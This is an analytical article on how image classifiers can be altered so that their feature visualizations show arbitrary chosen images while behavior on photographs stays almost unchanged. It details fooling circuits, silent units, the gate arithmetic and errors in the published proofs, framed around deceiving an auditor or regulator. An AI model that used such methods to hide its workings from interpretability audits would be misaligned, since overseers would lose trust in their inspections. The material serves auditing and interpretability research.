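# Networks whose feature visualizations are decoupled from their behavior on natural inputs

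## What is feature visualization, and when is it decoupled from behavior?

Feature visualization is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. It starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it step by step until one chosen part of the network responds as strongly as possible. Researchers take the final image to show what that part detects. If the image is full of feathers, for example, they conclude that the part detects feathers. Researchers have used such images since 2009, and many of their ideas about what happens inside vision networks come from them.

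This reading can fail completely. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) altered a standard image classifier so that its visualizations showed whatever they chose, such as the Mona Lisa, while the network still classified photographs almost exactly as before. A visualization is decoupled if someone can change it in this way without changing the network's responses to photographs. Whether a given network has a decoupled visualization depends on what "behavior" and "unchanged" mean, and researchers use both words loosely.

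### Making a visualization

An image classifier is a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of the layer below. People usually visualize the units in these layers. In a fully connected layer, a unit is a single neuron that computes u(x) = ReLU(Wx + b), where x is its inputs, W its weights and b a constant. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a convolutional layer, a unit is a channel, which applies a small filter at every position to produce a grid of numbers. A unit's output is called its activation. In the last layer, each unit stands for one class, and its activation is the network's evidence for that class.

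Training holds the photographs fixed and changes the weights. Activation maximization holds the weights fixed and searches for the input that makes a unit respond most strongly. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, who introduced it, wrote the problem as

x* = arg max h(θ, x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ,

where h is the unit's activation, θ the parameters of the trained network and ρ a fixed overall magnitude for the image. Without that bound one could raise many activations simply by making the image more intense.

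Feature visualization creates an image that strongly activates a unit in a network, rather than searching a dataset for the photographs that activate it most. For each pixel, the gradient gives whether a slightly higher value would raise the activation, and by how much. To make the image, gradient ascent adds a small multiple of the gradient to a starting image, recomputes the gradient for the new image, and repeats.

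Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, published settings for GoogLeNet (another name for the classifier Inception-V1) that give a good idea of a full run. The image starts as random noise. The computer stores it as Fourier coefficients, the strengths of the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to the image, and scales them so that all frequencies carry equal energy. It also recodes the colors to remove the correlations between them. Before each step it pads the image, shifts it at random by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5% either way, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding off. Then it computes the gradient and takes a step. In the notation of Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, the step is

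q ← q + ε ∇f(r(η(q))),

where q holds the Fourier coefficients, η turns them into an image, r applies the random shifts and rotations, f is the unit's activation and ε is the step size. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 of these steps with Adam, a common optimizer that adapts the step size as it goes.

Most of these techniques exist to suppress noise. Plain gradient ascent on pixels produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that still make the network respond strongly. Olah and colleagues called this a kind of cheating, because it activates neurons in ways that don't occur in real life. They suspected that these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network err. The random shifts filter out patterns that work only at one exact position, and the Fourier scaling slows the growth of fine detail.

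A feature visualization depends on the optimization procedure as well as on the unit, and when to stop optimizing is a matter of taste. Olah and colleagues noticed that the optimization keeps improving with many times more steps, so a run ends before it has converged. Geirhos and colleagues stopped at 512 steps by default. For some images in their opening figure, they stopped at whichever step looked best, which was the sixth in two cases, and they remark that there is no principled way to choose.

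### What its authors expected it to show

Erhan and colleagues worked with very small images: handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and photograph patches of 12 × 12 pixels. They started the ascent from nine different random images and found, to their surprise, that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. This was no longer true for patches of only 20 × 20 pixels, and they doubted that anyone would find a simple picture of a higher-layer unit for larger images.

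*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied feature visualization to convolutional image classifiers. Much of the later work went into regularization, that is, constraints that steer the search towards something a person can recognize. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) added several such constraints because earlier versions had given less recognizable images. Within about two years, other groups had penalized differences between neighboring pixels, blurred the image as it formed, shifted it randomly, and used a separate generative network to produce it. Using a generative network gives the most photorealistic results, but we can no longer tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generator.

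In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) still use the 2017 Fourier-based method as their standard baseline, alongside MACO, a method from 2023. MACO fixes the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients to those of a typical image and optimizes only their phases. They found that on newer architectures both methods produce highly repetitive patterns that are hard to interpret.

The claims made for feature visualization grew stronger as the images improved. Erhan and colleagues had argued only that the pattern with the maximal response "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". Olah and colleagues wrote that optimization can reveal "what a model is really looking for", because it separates the causes of a response from things that merely occur alongside them in photographs. Google Research announced their article under the same title on 7 November 2017 and said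 the method could visualize what every neuron of GoogLeNet detects. In a 2019 survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune wanted the method included in the testbeds for AI applications, as quoted by Geirhos and colleagues. By then, it was being proposed for auditing networks as well as exploring them.

The 2017 article also contains a caution: "By itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding." In one of its examples, the visualization of a unit contained eyes and downward-curving edges, and a reader would have taken the unit for a detector of the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then made the optimizer produce several images that had to differ from one another. Some had no eyes, and in one the edges curved upward, but all of them showed fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed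 that it responds to fur, including one of a spoon whose texture and color resembled dog fur. Nobody had tampered with this network, yet the first visualization, which correctly showed what excites the unit most, was a poor guide to what else excites it.

Leavitt and Morcos warned in 2020, in a passage that Geirhos and colleagues quote, that feature visualizations encourage people to assume they are representative of a neuron's behavior. A visualization is decoupled from that behavior when this assumption is completely wrong.

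### Two images for one behavior, one image for two behaviors

Write m(u) for the visualization that a method m gives for a unit u, and call two units equivalent if they behave alike on natural input, meaning photographs of the kind on which people trained and tested the network. Geirhos and colleagues call a method unreliable if one can change a unit's visualization without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. In symbols, there would be units u and v such that

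m(u) ≠ m(v), although u and v are equivalent.

The formula they actually print beneath this definition is a different one. It requires units u and v such that

m(u) = m(v), although u and v are not equivalent.

The paper's verbal definition describes networks that behave the same but have different feature visualizations, while its formula describes networks that behave differently but have the same visualization. Neither condition implies the other, and they limit what a reader can infer from a visualization in different ways.

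A feature visualization is called decoupled when it can change while the unit's behavior on natural inputs stays the same. Suppose an auditor compares last year's network with this year's and finds that a unit that used to visualize as feathers now visualizes as a donut. If visualizations can be decoupled, she cannot conclude that the unit responds differently to any photograph. Worse, if the network's builder could choose the image, then the image is no evidence at all about what the unit does.

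When two units behave differently but have the same visualization, the image may be genuinely produced by the unit and still not show what the unit does. A reader who sees a donut cannot tell whether the unit responds to donuts, to donuts and car tires, or to feathers. Some of this ambiguity is inevitable, because a single image cannot record a unit's response to every possible photograph, and two units can respond most strongly to the same image while differing on all others. The printed formula requires only one such pair, so nearly every way of summarizing a unit would fail by its standard. The problem becomes serious when the behaviors behind one image differ greatly and when such pairs are easy to find.

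Two units can respond identically to a fixed set of photographs and still have different feature visualizations, because gradient ascent uses their responses to images that are not photographs. A method that used only their responses to the fixed set, such as listing the top-activating images, would give the same result for both units.

The mismatch between words and formula matters little for the paper itself, because its main example has both faults. Geirhos and colleagues add a unit A that responds to photographs of feathers just as an existing unit F does, but its visualization shows a donut, like that of another existing unit D. A therefore matches F in behavior but not in visualization, and matches D in visualization but not in behavior.

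Each run of feature visualization starts from different noise and ends in a slightly different image, so any experiment also needs a margin for what counts as the same image. Bareeva and colleagues account for this by repeating every visualization 100 times. When they manipulated a network's "wolf spider" unit, the average similarity between its visualization and the target image rose from 0.53 to 0.69. The standard deviation between runs was 0.02, so the increase is well outside what different starting noise would produce.

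### Three meanings of "unchanged behavior"

Geirhos and colleagues claim "identical behavior on natural input" on their conference poster, but in the paper they claim only that the behavior is essentially the same. How close it is to identical depends on what is measured. Experiments in this field measure at least three things: the network's accuracy, its individual predictions, and the activations of the unit whose visualization has changed.

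Accuracy is the weakest test of whether two networks behave the same way. Two networks that each classify 70% of a test set correctly can disagree on 60% of it if their errors fall on different photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested Inception-V1 on the validation photographs of ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs, with 1,000 classes. After they changed all the visualizations in the network's last layer, its accuracy fell from 69.146% to 68.744%. This small drop does not by itself show how many individual answers changed, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones.

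They compared the original and altered networks' predictions photograph by photograph on two other datasets. On ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet, the two networks gave the same answer for 9,952 of 10,000 photographs. On NINCO, which contains only objects outside those classes, they did so for 5,797 of 5,878, or 98.62%. A different construction, which relies on units that are inactive on natural images, changed no predictions on either dataset. For the ImageNet validation set, the appendix reports 99.49% identical predictions and refers to the main text, but the main text gives 99.49% as the accuracy of a classifier that distinguishes photographs from visualizations. The two quantities are related, since the altered network can give a wrong answer for a photograph that this classifier misjudges, but they are not interchangeable.

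A network's activations can change while its predictions stay the same, because a prediction depends only on which output is largest. This is true of output units as well as units deep inside the network. Different measures of behavior can therefore give different results. For example, Bareeva and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50, another standard classifier, to alter the visualization of its wolf spider unit. The unit's AUROC, the probability that a random photograph of a wolf spider activates it more than a random photograph of something else, was 1.00 before and after. The network's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%. The lists of the 100 photographs that activated the unit most before and after retraining had a Jaccard index (shared items divided by all items on either list) of 0.56, which means they had about 72 photographs in common. So the unit still distinguished wolf spiders from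 everything else, but its ranking of the photographs it responded to most had changed noticeably.

A claim of decoupling depends on the unit's activations on natural inputs. If the unit's responses to photographs have changed, a new visualization might simply be a correct picture of a changed unit. Bareeva and colleagues raise this objection against a rival retraining method by Nanfack and colleagues, which aims to preserve performance on the main task without explicitly preserving the network's internal representations, and so may have altered the mechanism along with the explanation. Equal activations on all natural inputs would answer the objection, since nothing downstream of the unit could then differ either. Experimenters can check this only on the photographs they have, so even the strictest result is established only for those photographs.

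### Why there is room for a gap

A 224 × 224 color image, the size Geirhos and colleagues used, consists of 150,528 numbers. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of such images, and training directly constrains the network only there. Elsewhere, a unit can respond in almost any way without affecting test results. In Bareeva and colleagues' construction, the manipulated unit f* equals the original unit f everywhere except on a set M, where it follows another function that leads the gradient ascent used for visualization to a chosen image. M contains the ascent's likely starting points and the images it passes through. If M contains no photographs, the unit's behavior on natural inputs is unchanged, and the builder can choose what the visualization shows.

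The decoupling therefore depends on whether the ascent avoids images that resemble photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by training a small classifier to tell the two kinds of image apart. They ran 35 visualizations for each of the 1,000 output units of Inception-V1 and saved 15 images from each run, spaced logarithmically from start to finish, which gave 525,000 synthetic images. They trained the classifier on nine tenths of these and the 1,281,167 photographs in the ImageNet training set. The synthetic test images came from units that the classifier had not encountered. A network of six convolutional layers with 16 channels each correctly identified 99.66% of the photographs and 99.31% of the synthetic images, or 99.49% overall. People can see the difference too, since a run begins as noise, ends as a synthetic-looking pattern, and never resembles a photograph along the way.

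They also prove that decoupling is possible whenever the images that arise during optimization and the natural images have disjoint support, meaning that no image belongs to both groups. Let d be the unit whose visualization the builder wants to display and f the unit whose behavior the builder wants to keep. Then a network exists whose output equals d on the optimization images with probability 1 and equals f on the natural images with probability 1. The proof uses the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that some network can tell the two groups apart but not that a small one can. The classifier shows that a small network can do so with an error rate of about half a percent.

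The result holds for any optimization algorithm and any starting images, as long as the optimization never visits one of the natural images. The classifier's accuracy suggests that this condition is plausible for runs that start from noise. Starting from a natural image would break the condition at the first step.

Visualizations also usually activate a unit much more strongly than any natural image does, because the ascent pushes the activation as high as it can. A builder can exploit this difference without a classifier, by adding a component to the network that activates only above the natural range. Strength is a less dependable signal than appearance, though. Geirhos and colleagues examined a ResNet-50 after adversarial training, which hardens a network against small malicious changes to its input, and found that the two ranges of activation were closer together. For some units, a natural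 image produced a slightly higher activation than the visualization did. Yet the classifier from their earlier experiment, trained on visualizations of a different network, still recognized visualizations of this one with 99.19% accuracy.

Erhan and colleagues, who invented the method, noted in 2009 that their optimized pixel values could fall outside the range of the data, and that forcing them into that range gave worse results for the digits. They accepted this because they wanted something like a filter and did not need an example of the data. Görgün and colleagues regard the distance from natural images as a defect. Instead of maximizing activation, they adjust the image until its activations in several layers are distributed as they are for real photographs. If such images became hard to tell from photographs, someone building a decoupled network would lose the difference that decoupling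 depends on.

### The assumed setting

Geirhos and colleagues assume that the builder can change anything about the model, including its architecture, but can't change the visualization method, its settings, or the random image it starts from. Bareeva and colleagues restrict the builder further by leaving the architecture unchanged, but they assume that the builder knows the distribution of starting images. To motivate their work, Geirhos and colleagues imagine a startup that wants to hide some aspect of its model from a regulator whose audit relies on feature visualization. They add that such a scenario may rarely be plausible, and that they mainly wanted a proof of concept.

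It matters a good deal that the builder knows the visualization method in advance, because they can then make a network that fools it. Whether one network could fool every method remains open. Geirhos and colleagues concede that an updated visualization method could probably defeat a given manipulated network without much difficulty, after which the builder could adapt again. They expect each side to keep adapting to the other, as attackers and defenders do with adversarial examples. But merely varying the settings may not help an auditor much. When Geirhos and colleagues switched off all the random shifts, scalings and rotations, the visualizations changed substantially, but the classifier detected them as accurately as before, even though it had never trained on such images.

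## How does a fooling circuit give a unit an arbitrary visualization?

A fooling circuit is a small group of units added to a finished network. It detects whether the input is a photograph or an image being optimized, and outputs a different signal for each. Geirhos and colleagues, who built one, cite Volkswagen's diesel cars as a precedent. The cars detected when they were on an emissions test and ran cleaner only then.

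### Six units

The circuit that makes a feather detector display a donut has six parts:

- F is an existing unit that responds to feathers. The builder wants to keep its responses to photographs.
- D is an existing unit that responds to donuts. The builder wants to show its visualization.
- E is a classifier that takes in the image and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image under optimization.
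- B and C are gates. B passes on or blocks the signal from D, and C does the same for F.
- A adds B and C together. The builder can connect it to everything that F used to feed, so that an auditor who wants to visualize the feather detector will visualize A.

The gates need one constant, k, which the builder sets at least as high as any value that D or F reaches. They compute

B = max(0, D − kE)

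C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C.

These are ordinary network operations: weighted sums, constants and ReLUs.

Suppose D is 3 and F is 7 for some image, and k is 10. If the image is a photograph, E is 1. Then B is max(0, 3 − 10) = 0 and C is max(0, 7 + 10 − 10) = 7, so A is 7, the same as F. If the image comes from an optimization run, E is 0. Then B is 3 and C is max(0, 7 − 10) = 0, so A is 3, the same as D. In each case, k makes the input to one gate's ReLU negative, so that gate outputs 0.

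The circuit fails if k is too small or if the classifier gives an answer between 0 and 1. With the same D and F, the results are:

| k | E | B | C | A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 | equals F, as intended |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | equals D, as intended |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | equals neither |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | equals neither |

When k is 5, photographs still give the right result, because 5 is enough to block a D of 3. But it is too small to block an F of 7, so on optimized images C still outputs 2. Gradient ascent would then maximize D + F − 5 and produce a mixture of donuts and feathers.

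A larger k makes the error from an undecided classifier worse. If E is 0.95 for a photograph instead of 1, A falls short of F by 0.05k, which is 0.5 when k is 10 and 5 when k is 100. E should therefore be exactly 0 or exactly 1. The classifier that Geirhos and colleagues describe outputs a single unbounded number, which has to be converted to one of these values. Two ReLUs are enough, because max(0, t) − max(0, t − 1) is 0 whenever t is below 0 and 1 whenever t is above 1. If t is a large multiple of the classifier's output, few images give a t between 0 and 1.

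The arithmetic also assumes that D and F are never negative. This is true of units that end in a ReLU, but the class scores in a network's last layer can be negative, and B would turn a score of −2 into 0. The builder can avoid this by adding a constant to D and F before the gates and subtracting it from A afterwards.

The finished unit does respond to the donut image that the auditor gets. But if she shows the network a photograph of a donut, E is 1 and A equals F, the feather detector's response, which is presumably low for a donut.

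### Which path carries the gradient

Gradient ascent uses the circuit's gradient, so the circuit has to pass on D's gradient as well as its value. A ReLU passes a gradient on unchanged when its input is positive and blocks it when its input is negative. In a run that starts from noise, E is 0. B then equals D and passes on D's gradient, while C's input is negative, so C blocks F's gradient. The gradient of A is therefore the gradient of D, and the ascent takes the same steps as it would for the original donut unit. F doesn't affect the picture as long as it stays below k.

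There is also a path through E, since both gates depend on it. Where only B is active,

∇A = ∇D − k∇E,

and where only C is active,

∇A = ∇F + k∇E.

If E is flat around the current image, ∇E is zero and these equations reduce to ∇D and ∇F. If E changes gradually, its gradient is multiplied by k and could easily outweigh the other terms. Where B is active, this would push the image away from anything that resembles a photograph, which would do little harm to the builder's aim. Where C is active, it would push the image towards patterns that raise E, which need not look like a photograph to a person because small classifiers have adversarial examples too. A classifier that jumps sharply from 0 to 1 avoids both effects. It also hides the switch from the optimizer, because the gradient never points towards the images on which A behaves like F.

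If an auditor instead started from a photograph, E would be 1 at first, so the ascent would increase F and add feathers. Once the image looked synthetic enough for E to drop to 0, the ascent would switch to increasing D. The value of A would jump at that moment, and the jump would be visible in a log of the run.

### Does such a network always exist?

Geirhos and colleagues back the construction with two lemmas. Lemma 1 covers the arithmetic of the gates. For any x and y that are at least 0, and any k ≥ max(x, y), let

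N(x, y, z) = max(0, x − kz) + max(0, y + kz − k).

Then N(x, y, 0) = x and N(x, y, 1) = y. When z = 0, the first term is x and the second is max(0, y − k), which is 0 because k is at least y. When z = 1, the first term is max(0, x − k), which is 0 because k is at least x, and the second is y. In the donut example, x = 3 and y = 7.

Lemma 2 is the general existence result from the previous section: if optimized and natural images have disjoint support, some network N equals D on the optimized images and F on the natural ones, with probability 1. The lemma describes an optimization run as a random starting image X₀ followed by

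Xₙ₊₁ = Opt(D, Xₙ),

where Opt is any optimization algorithm.

The published proof of Lemma 2 has two errors. One is that it sends E to gate B but "not E" (1 − E) to gate C, although Lemma 1 requires both gates to receive the same signal. With "not E", gate C becomes max(0, F − kE). For D = 3, F = 7 and k = 10, the unit would then output 0 on a photograph and 3 + 7 = 10 on an optimized image. It would no longer respond to feathers, and its visualization would mix both patterns. The error is understandable, since "not E" would be the right signal if C had the same form as B. Sending E to both gates fixes it.

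The other slip is in the choice of k. The proof sets k to the largest value that D takes on natural or optimized images. But on optimized images, the circuit is supposed to pass on D and C has to block F, and the printed k does not depend on F. If D never exceeds 5, the rule gives k = 5, and an optimized image with D = 3 and F = 7 produces the faulty output of 5 in the table above. The second D in the formula is probably a misprint for F, since the proof says that k exists because both D and F are bounded.

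The lemma is about running the optimizer on D, but an auditor runs it on the new unit N. For the two runs to match, N has to equal D in a small neighborhood of every image the run visits, because a gradient depends on values around a point as well as at it. The functions x and x², for example, agree at 0 and at 1 but have different slopes at both. If N equals D in these neighborhoods, the first gradient is the same in both runs, so both reach the same second image, and the same argument applies at every later step.

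A builder can meet this condition in theory. Pixel values are bounded, so if the natural and optimized images form two disjoint closed sets, there is some minimum distance between them. A continuous function can then be 0 on all the optimized images and 1 on all the natural ones. By the universal approximation theorem, some network g comes within 1/8 of that function everywhere. Let E be 2g − 1/2, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, so that E is exactly 0 wherever g is below 1/4. On the optimized images g is at most 1/8, and since g is continuous, it also stays below 1/4 in a small neighborhood around each of them. If k is slightly larger than F's maximum on those images, C stays shut in the same neighborhoods, and N and D have the same gradient there.

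This repaired argument works for gradient ascent, which uses the unit's values only near the images it visits. Those images include the shifted, scaled and rotated copies that the network receives at each step, so E has to output 0 for the copies too. The argument no longer covers every optimization algorithm. For example, a method that ranked a collection of photographs by the unit's response would use N only where N equals F, so the circuit would not affect the ranking.

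Gaussian noise, the usual starting point, also does not strictly meet the condition of disjoint support, because it can produce any image, including one that looks like a photograph. The chance of this is too small to matter in practice, but "with probability 1" should be "with probability extremely close to 1".

### Permuted and hard-coded pictures

D can be any signal that a network can compute, not just a donut detector. Geirhos and colleagues used two kinds.

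In the permuted version, each unit of a layer takes its D from another unit of the same layer, so it displays an ordinary visualization that belongs to that other unit. This is harder to notice than a famous painting would be, because each image looks normal on its own. All the units can share one classifier, so the 1,000 class units of an ImageNet network need only that classifier and 3,000 additional units for the gates and outputs.

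In the hard-coded version, D is a new unit whose weights are a picture. Geirhos and colleagues used the *Mona Lisa*, Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* and a photograph of terrier puppies, all cropped to 224 × 224 pixels. They created a convolutional layer with a single filter of that size, which covers the whole input and therefore produces just one number. They set each weight to the corresponding value of the picture divided by 224², or 50,176. With m for the picture, x for the input and b for a constant,

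D(x) = b + (m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + … + m₁₅₀,₅₂₈x₁₅₀,₅₂₈) / 224².

The division guards against overflow. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it keeps the sum between 0 and 3, so k can also be small.

The gradient of D with respect to each pixel is simply that pixel's weight. The whole gradient is therefore m/224², a faint copy of the picture, and it is the same for every input. Plain gradient ascent with step size ε gives

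xₙ = x₀ + nεm/224²

after n steps. Each step adds another faint copy, until the *Mona Lisa* drowns out the noise.

Geirhos and colleagues report that the method recovers the original pictures "to some degree", with distortion from the transformations used during optimization. The optimizer adjusts Fourier coefficients and recoded colors instead of raw pixels. It also shifts the image at random before each step, so successive copies do not line up exactly.

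The picture is the input that activates D most only if the search limits the image in the right way. If the search bounds the image's overall magnitude, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009, the maximum is the picture itself, scaled to the permitted magnitude. But if each pixel may take any value from 0 to 1, D is largest when every pixel with a positive weight is at 1. For a picture with no completely black values, that is a blank white image. The *Mona Lisa* appears during the ascent toward this maximum, and the ascent has to stop before the picture fades.

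This explains why Geirhos and colleagues ended some of the runs in their opening figure so early. They chose the stopping points by eye, and the three visualizations that appear to be the hard-coded pictures use 6, 32 and 6 steps. They write that longer runs gave similar but oversaturated images. An auditor who always ran 512 steps would therefore probably still recognize the picture, but it would be uglier than the one in the figure.

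Hard-coding a photograph also makes the visualization somewhat harder to classify as synthetic, because the image looks more like a natural photograph as the ascent gets closer to a faithful picture of puppies. If E switched to 1, the gradient would come from F. Distortion and oversaturation reduce this risk by keeping the image looking synthetic. The classifier's accuracy figures don't settle how large the risk is, because they come from visualizations of ordinary class units.

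### How well it works on Inception-V1

The real classifier has fewer than 30,000 weights, compared with several million in Inception-V1, and Geirhos and colleagues trained it for only eight passes through the data. Its synthetic training images come from logarithmically spaced steps, so they cover the early, noisy part of a run well. This matters because a circuit that failed at the start of a run could send the ascent towards F before the donut formed.

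The classifier's average error rate on optimized images was 0.69%, but this doesn't show how the errors were distributed across runs. If they were spread evenly, three or four of the 512 steps in a run would follow F instead of D, which would hardly affect the result. If they were concentrated in the runs of a few units, those units might keep something of their original visualizations.

Errors on photographs matter more to someone who uses the network. When E is 0 for a photograph, every manipulated unit outputs the value of its D. In a permuted last layer, this shuffles the scores of the 1,000 classes, so the network will almost certainly predict a different class, usually one unrelated to the photograph. These errors are rare, so the circuit leaves most predictions unchanged.

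The measured losses in accuracy are small. On the 50,000 validation photographs, the network's first answer was correct for 201 fewer photographs, which lowered its top-1 accuracy. The right class was among the five highest scores for 264 fewer photographs, which lowered top-5 accuracy from 88.858% to 88.330%.

These losses are slightly larger than the classifier's error rate can explain. If E is exactly 1 for a photograph, the altered network gives the original scores, so accuracy can fall only on photographs that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier got 0.34% of its test photographs wrong, but top-1 accuracy fell by 0.40 percentage points and top-5 accuracy by 0.53. Perhaps the classifier did worse on the validation photographs than on its own test photographs, or its output was not always exactly 0 or 1. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion, but it suggests that the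 working circuit was not quite the ideal switch of Lemma 1.

The network's predictions changed on 1.38% of images from NINCO, which contains unfamiliar objects, and on 0.48% of images from ImageNet-V2. Both rates are low, but a builder can most safely promise unchanged behavior for photographs like those used to train the classifier.

The circuit also has to work when the auditor changes the visualization method. The classifier still worked when Geirhos and colleagues switched off the random shifts, scaling and rotation. A method that produces photorealistic images, for instance by optimizing through a generative network, would be a much harder test, because E would have to distinguish those images from the photographs they are meant to resemble.

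For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues tested only the classifier and did not build the circuit. They argued that this was enough because the gates will work in any network once E is reliable. The argument is sound, but the circuit's behavior in that network is predicted rather than measured.

### D and F keep their own visualizations

One objection is that the circuit misleads an auditor only about A. The visualizations of D and F still show a donut and feathers, so someone who visualized every unit would find the original feather detector. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but reply that one misleading unit is enough to show that a unit's visualization can't be trusted. They leave building a network in which every unit misleads to future work.

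How much the objection helps an auditor depends on what she examines. If she wants to know what the network's output for some class responds to, she will visualize A, whose visualization is misleading. Finding feathers at F will not correct the mistake unless she also works out how F connects to A. She has a better chance if she examines all the units. C is active on photographs but has no gradient on noise, so an ascent that starts from noise leaves the image unchanged. A unit that responds to thousands of photographs but has no visualization ought to make her suspicious. The wiring would also reveal the circuit, since there is rarely a reason for a network to contain a separate classifier attached to pairs of gates, or a filter with the *Mona Lisa* in its weights.

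She could also look at the photographs that activate A most. A equals F on photographs, so these would show feathers, while the visualization showed a donut. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) treats this mismatch as a limitation of earlier manipulations, which changed either the synthetic visualization or the top-activating images but not both, and proposes an attack that changes both. A fooling circuit has this limitation by design, because keeping a unit's responses to photographs also keeps its top-activating photographs.

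Gate B does the opposite of C. It outputs 0 on every photograph the classifier recognizes and responds only to images under optimization. A builder can make such units without a classifier, because optimized images usually excite a unit more strongly than photographs do.

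## How can units that stay silent on natural images take over a visualization?

In their second construction, Geirhos and colleagues add silent units, which output zero for every photograph in the training set. The construction relies on the unusually high activations that optimized images produce, so it doesn't need a classifier. An optimized image eventually activates the silent units, which then largely determine what the image shows.

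The experiment with silent units uses a different network, a ResNet-50, and a randomly selected intermediate layer instead of the last layer, to show that there is more than one easy way to fool feature visualization.

### An added convolution

An ordinary block in this network computes

y = ReLU(BatchNorm(Conv(x, Θ), Ψ)).

Here x is the output of the layer below and Θ holds the filter weights. BatchNorm is a standard step that rescales the filter's response, with parameters Ψ. The builder leaves this block as it is and places a second convolution beside it:

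ȳ = y + Δy, where Δy = ReLU(Conv(x, Θ̄) + b).

The rest of the network now receives ȳ instead of y. The constant b is negative, so Δy stays at zero until the response of the added filter Θ̄ exceeds |b|. Suppose the filter's strongest response to any photograph is 12, and the builder sets b to −12. For photographs, the ReLU then never receives more than 0, so Δy is 0 and ȳ equals y. If an optimized image raises the filter's response to 60, Δy is 60 − 12 = 48. Because a convolution applies its filter at many positions, 12 has to be the maximum over all positions in all photographs.

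The added filter is a mixture of two others:

Θ̄ = αΘ + βΔΘ⊥.

ΔΘ⊥ is a filter orthogonal to the original one, so the products of their corresponding weights add up to zero. The numbers α and β set the strength of each part.

The original filter is in the mixture because something has to activate the added unit. When an auditor starts gradient ascent on ȳ, Δy is 0 and so is its gradient. The ascent therefore just increases y, which moves x in the direction of Θ. A step of size s in that direction changes the added filter's response by

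s(αΘ·Θ + βΘ·ΔΘ⊥) = sα‖Θ‖².

When α is positive, every step that excites the original unit more also excites the added unit. If α were 0, the ascent could increase y forever without bringing the added unit closer to its threshold.

Once Δy is above zero, its gradient with respect to x is αΘ + βΔΘ⊥. If the second term is much larger than the first, gradient ascent mostly adds the pattern the builder put into ΔΘ⊥. Without that term, the added unit would only reinforce the original visualization.

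A case with two numbers shows both stages. Let p be the response of the original filter and q that of the orthogonal one, with α = 1 and β = 3, so that the added filter's response is p + 3q. Photographs reach at most 6 for p and 2 for q, and one photograph reaches both, which gives the maximum of 12. Ignoring BatchNorm, y is simply p. If the ascent starts at p = 4 and q = 0 with a step size of 4, it goes as follows:

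| Step | p | q | Added filter's response | Δy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 60 | 48 |

For the first three steps, only the original pattern grows. In the fourth, the added unit is active, and the ascent increases the builder's pattern by 12 and the original by 8. Every later step adds the same amounts.

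A larger β would tip this balance further towards the builder's pattern. But photographs contain a little of that pattern too, so the added filter would also respond more strongly to them, and b would have to be more negative. With β = 10, the photograph with p = 6 and q = 2 would produce a response of 26. The ascent would then have to push p beyond 26 before the added unit became active. The construction therefore needs a wide gap between the activations that photographs produce and those that optimization can reach.

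The two filters are orthogonal only in the space of x. The auditor changes pixels, which the layers below turn into changes in x, so raising p will usually move q a little as well. The lower layers also limit which pictures the builder can choose, since ΔΘ⊥ can only combine features that they already compute. This may be why Geirhos and colleagues qualify their claim to steer visualizations to "(almost) arbitrarily chosen images". The hard-coded *Mona Lisa* filter in the fooling circuit had no such limit because it received the pixels directly.

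### The printed formula for the bias

For the added unit to be silent, b must be no greater than −M, where M is the added filter's largest response to any photograph. Geirhos and colleagues print a different rule:

b = −(α/β) · ȳ(max, natural).

The paper defines the last term as the maximal activation observed on natural input for the constructed filter Θ̄, which is M. Taken literally, the rule keeps the unit silent only if α is at least as large as β. In the example above, it gives b = −(1/3) · 12 = −4, so a photograph with a response of 12 would produce a Δy of 8 and the unit would not be silent.

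The formula therefore works only under an interpretation that the paper doesn't state, and the paper gives no values for α and β that would settle it. Perhaps α was at least as large as β, and the perturbation was strong because ΔΘ⊥ had large weights. Or perhaps the maximum belongs to the original filter, and the builder divides the whole mixture by β to get (α/β)Θ + ΔΘ⊥. The printed bias would then be just negative enough, as long as photographs don't excite the orthogonal part. Setting b to −M avoids the problem for any α and β. The measured results suggest that the bias in the experiment was negative enough, whichever rule produced it.

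### 512 units with one picture

Geirhos and colleagues applied the construction to all 512 units of one convolutional layer in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They chose the orthogonal parts so that every unit's visualization would resemble the first unit's. One way to find such a part is to take the first unit's filter and subtract the component parallel to the other unit's filter.

The resulting images are nearly identical for all 512 units in the layer, although the units still compute different things from photographs. An auditor relying on these images would conclude that every unit detects the same feature. Top-1 and top-5 accuracy on the validation photographs did not change. The altered network also gave the same prediction as the original for all 10,000 photographs in ImageNet-V2 and all 5,878 in NINCO.

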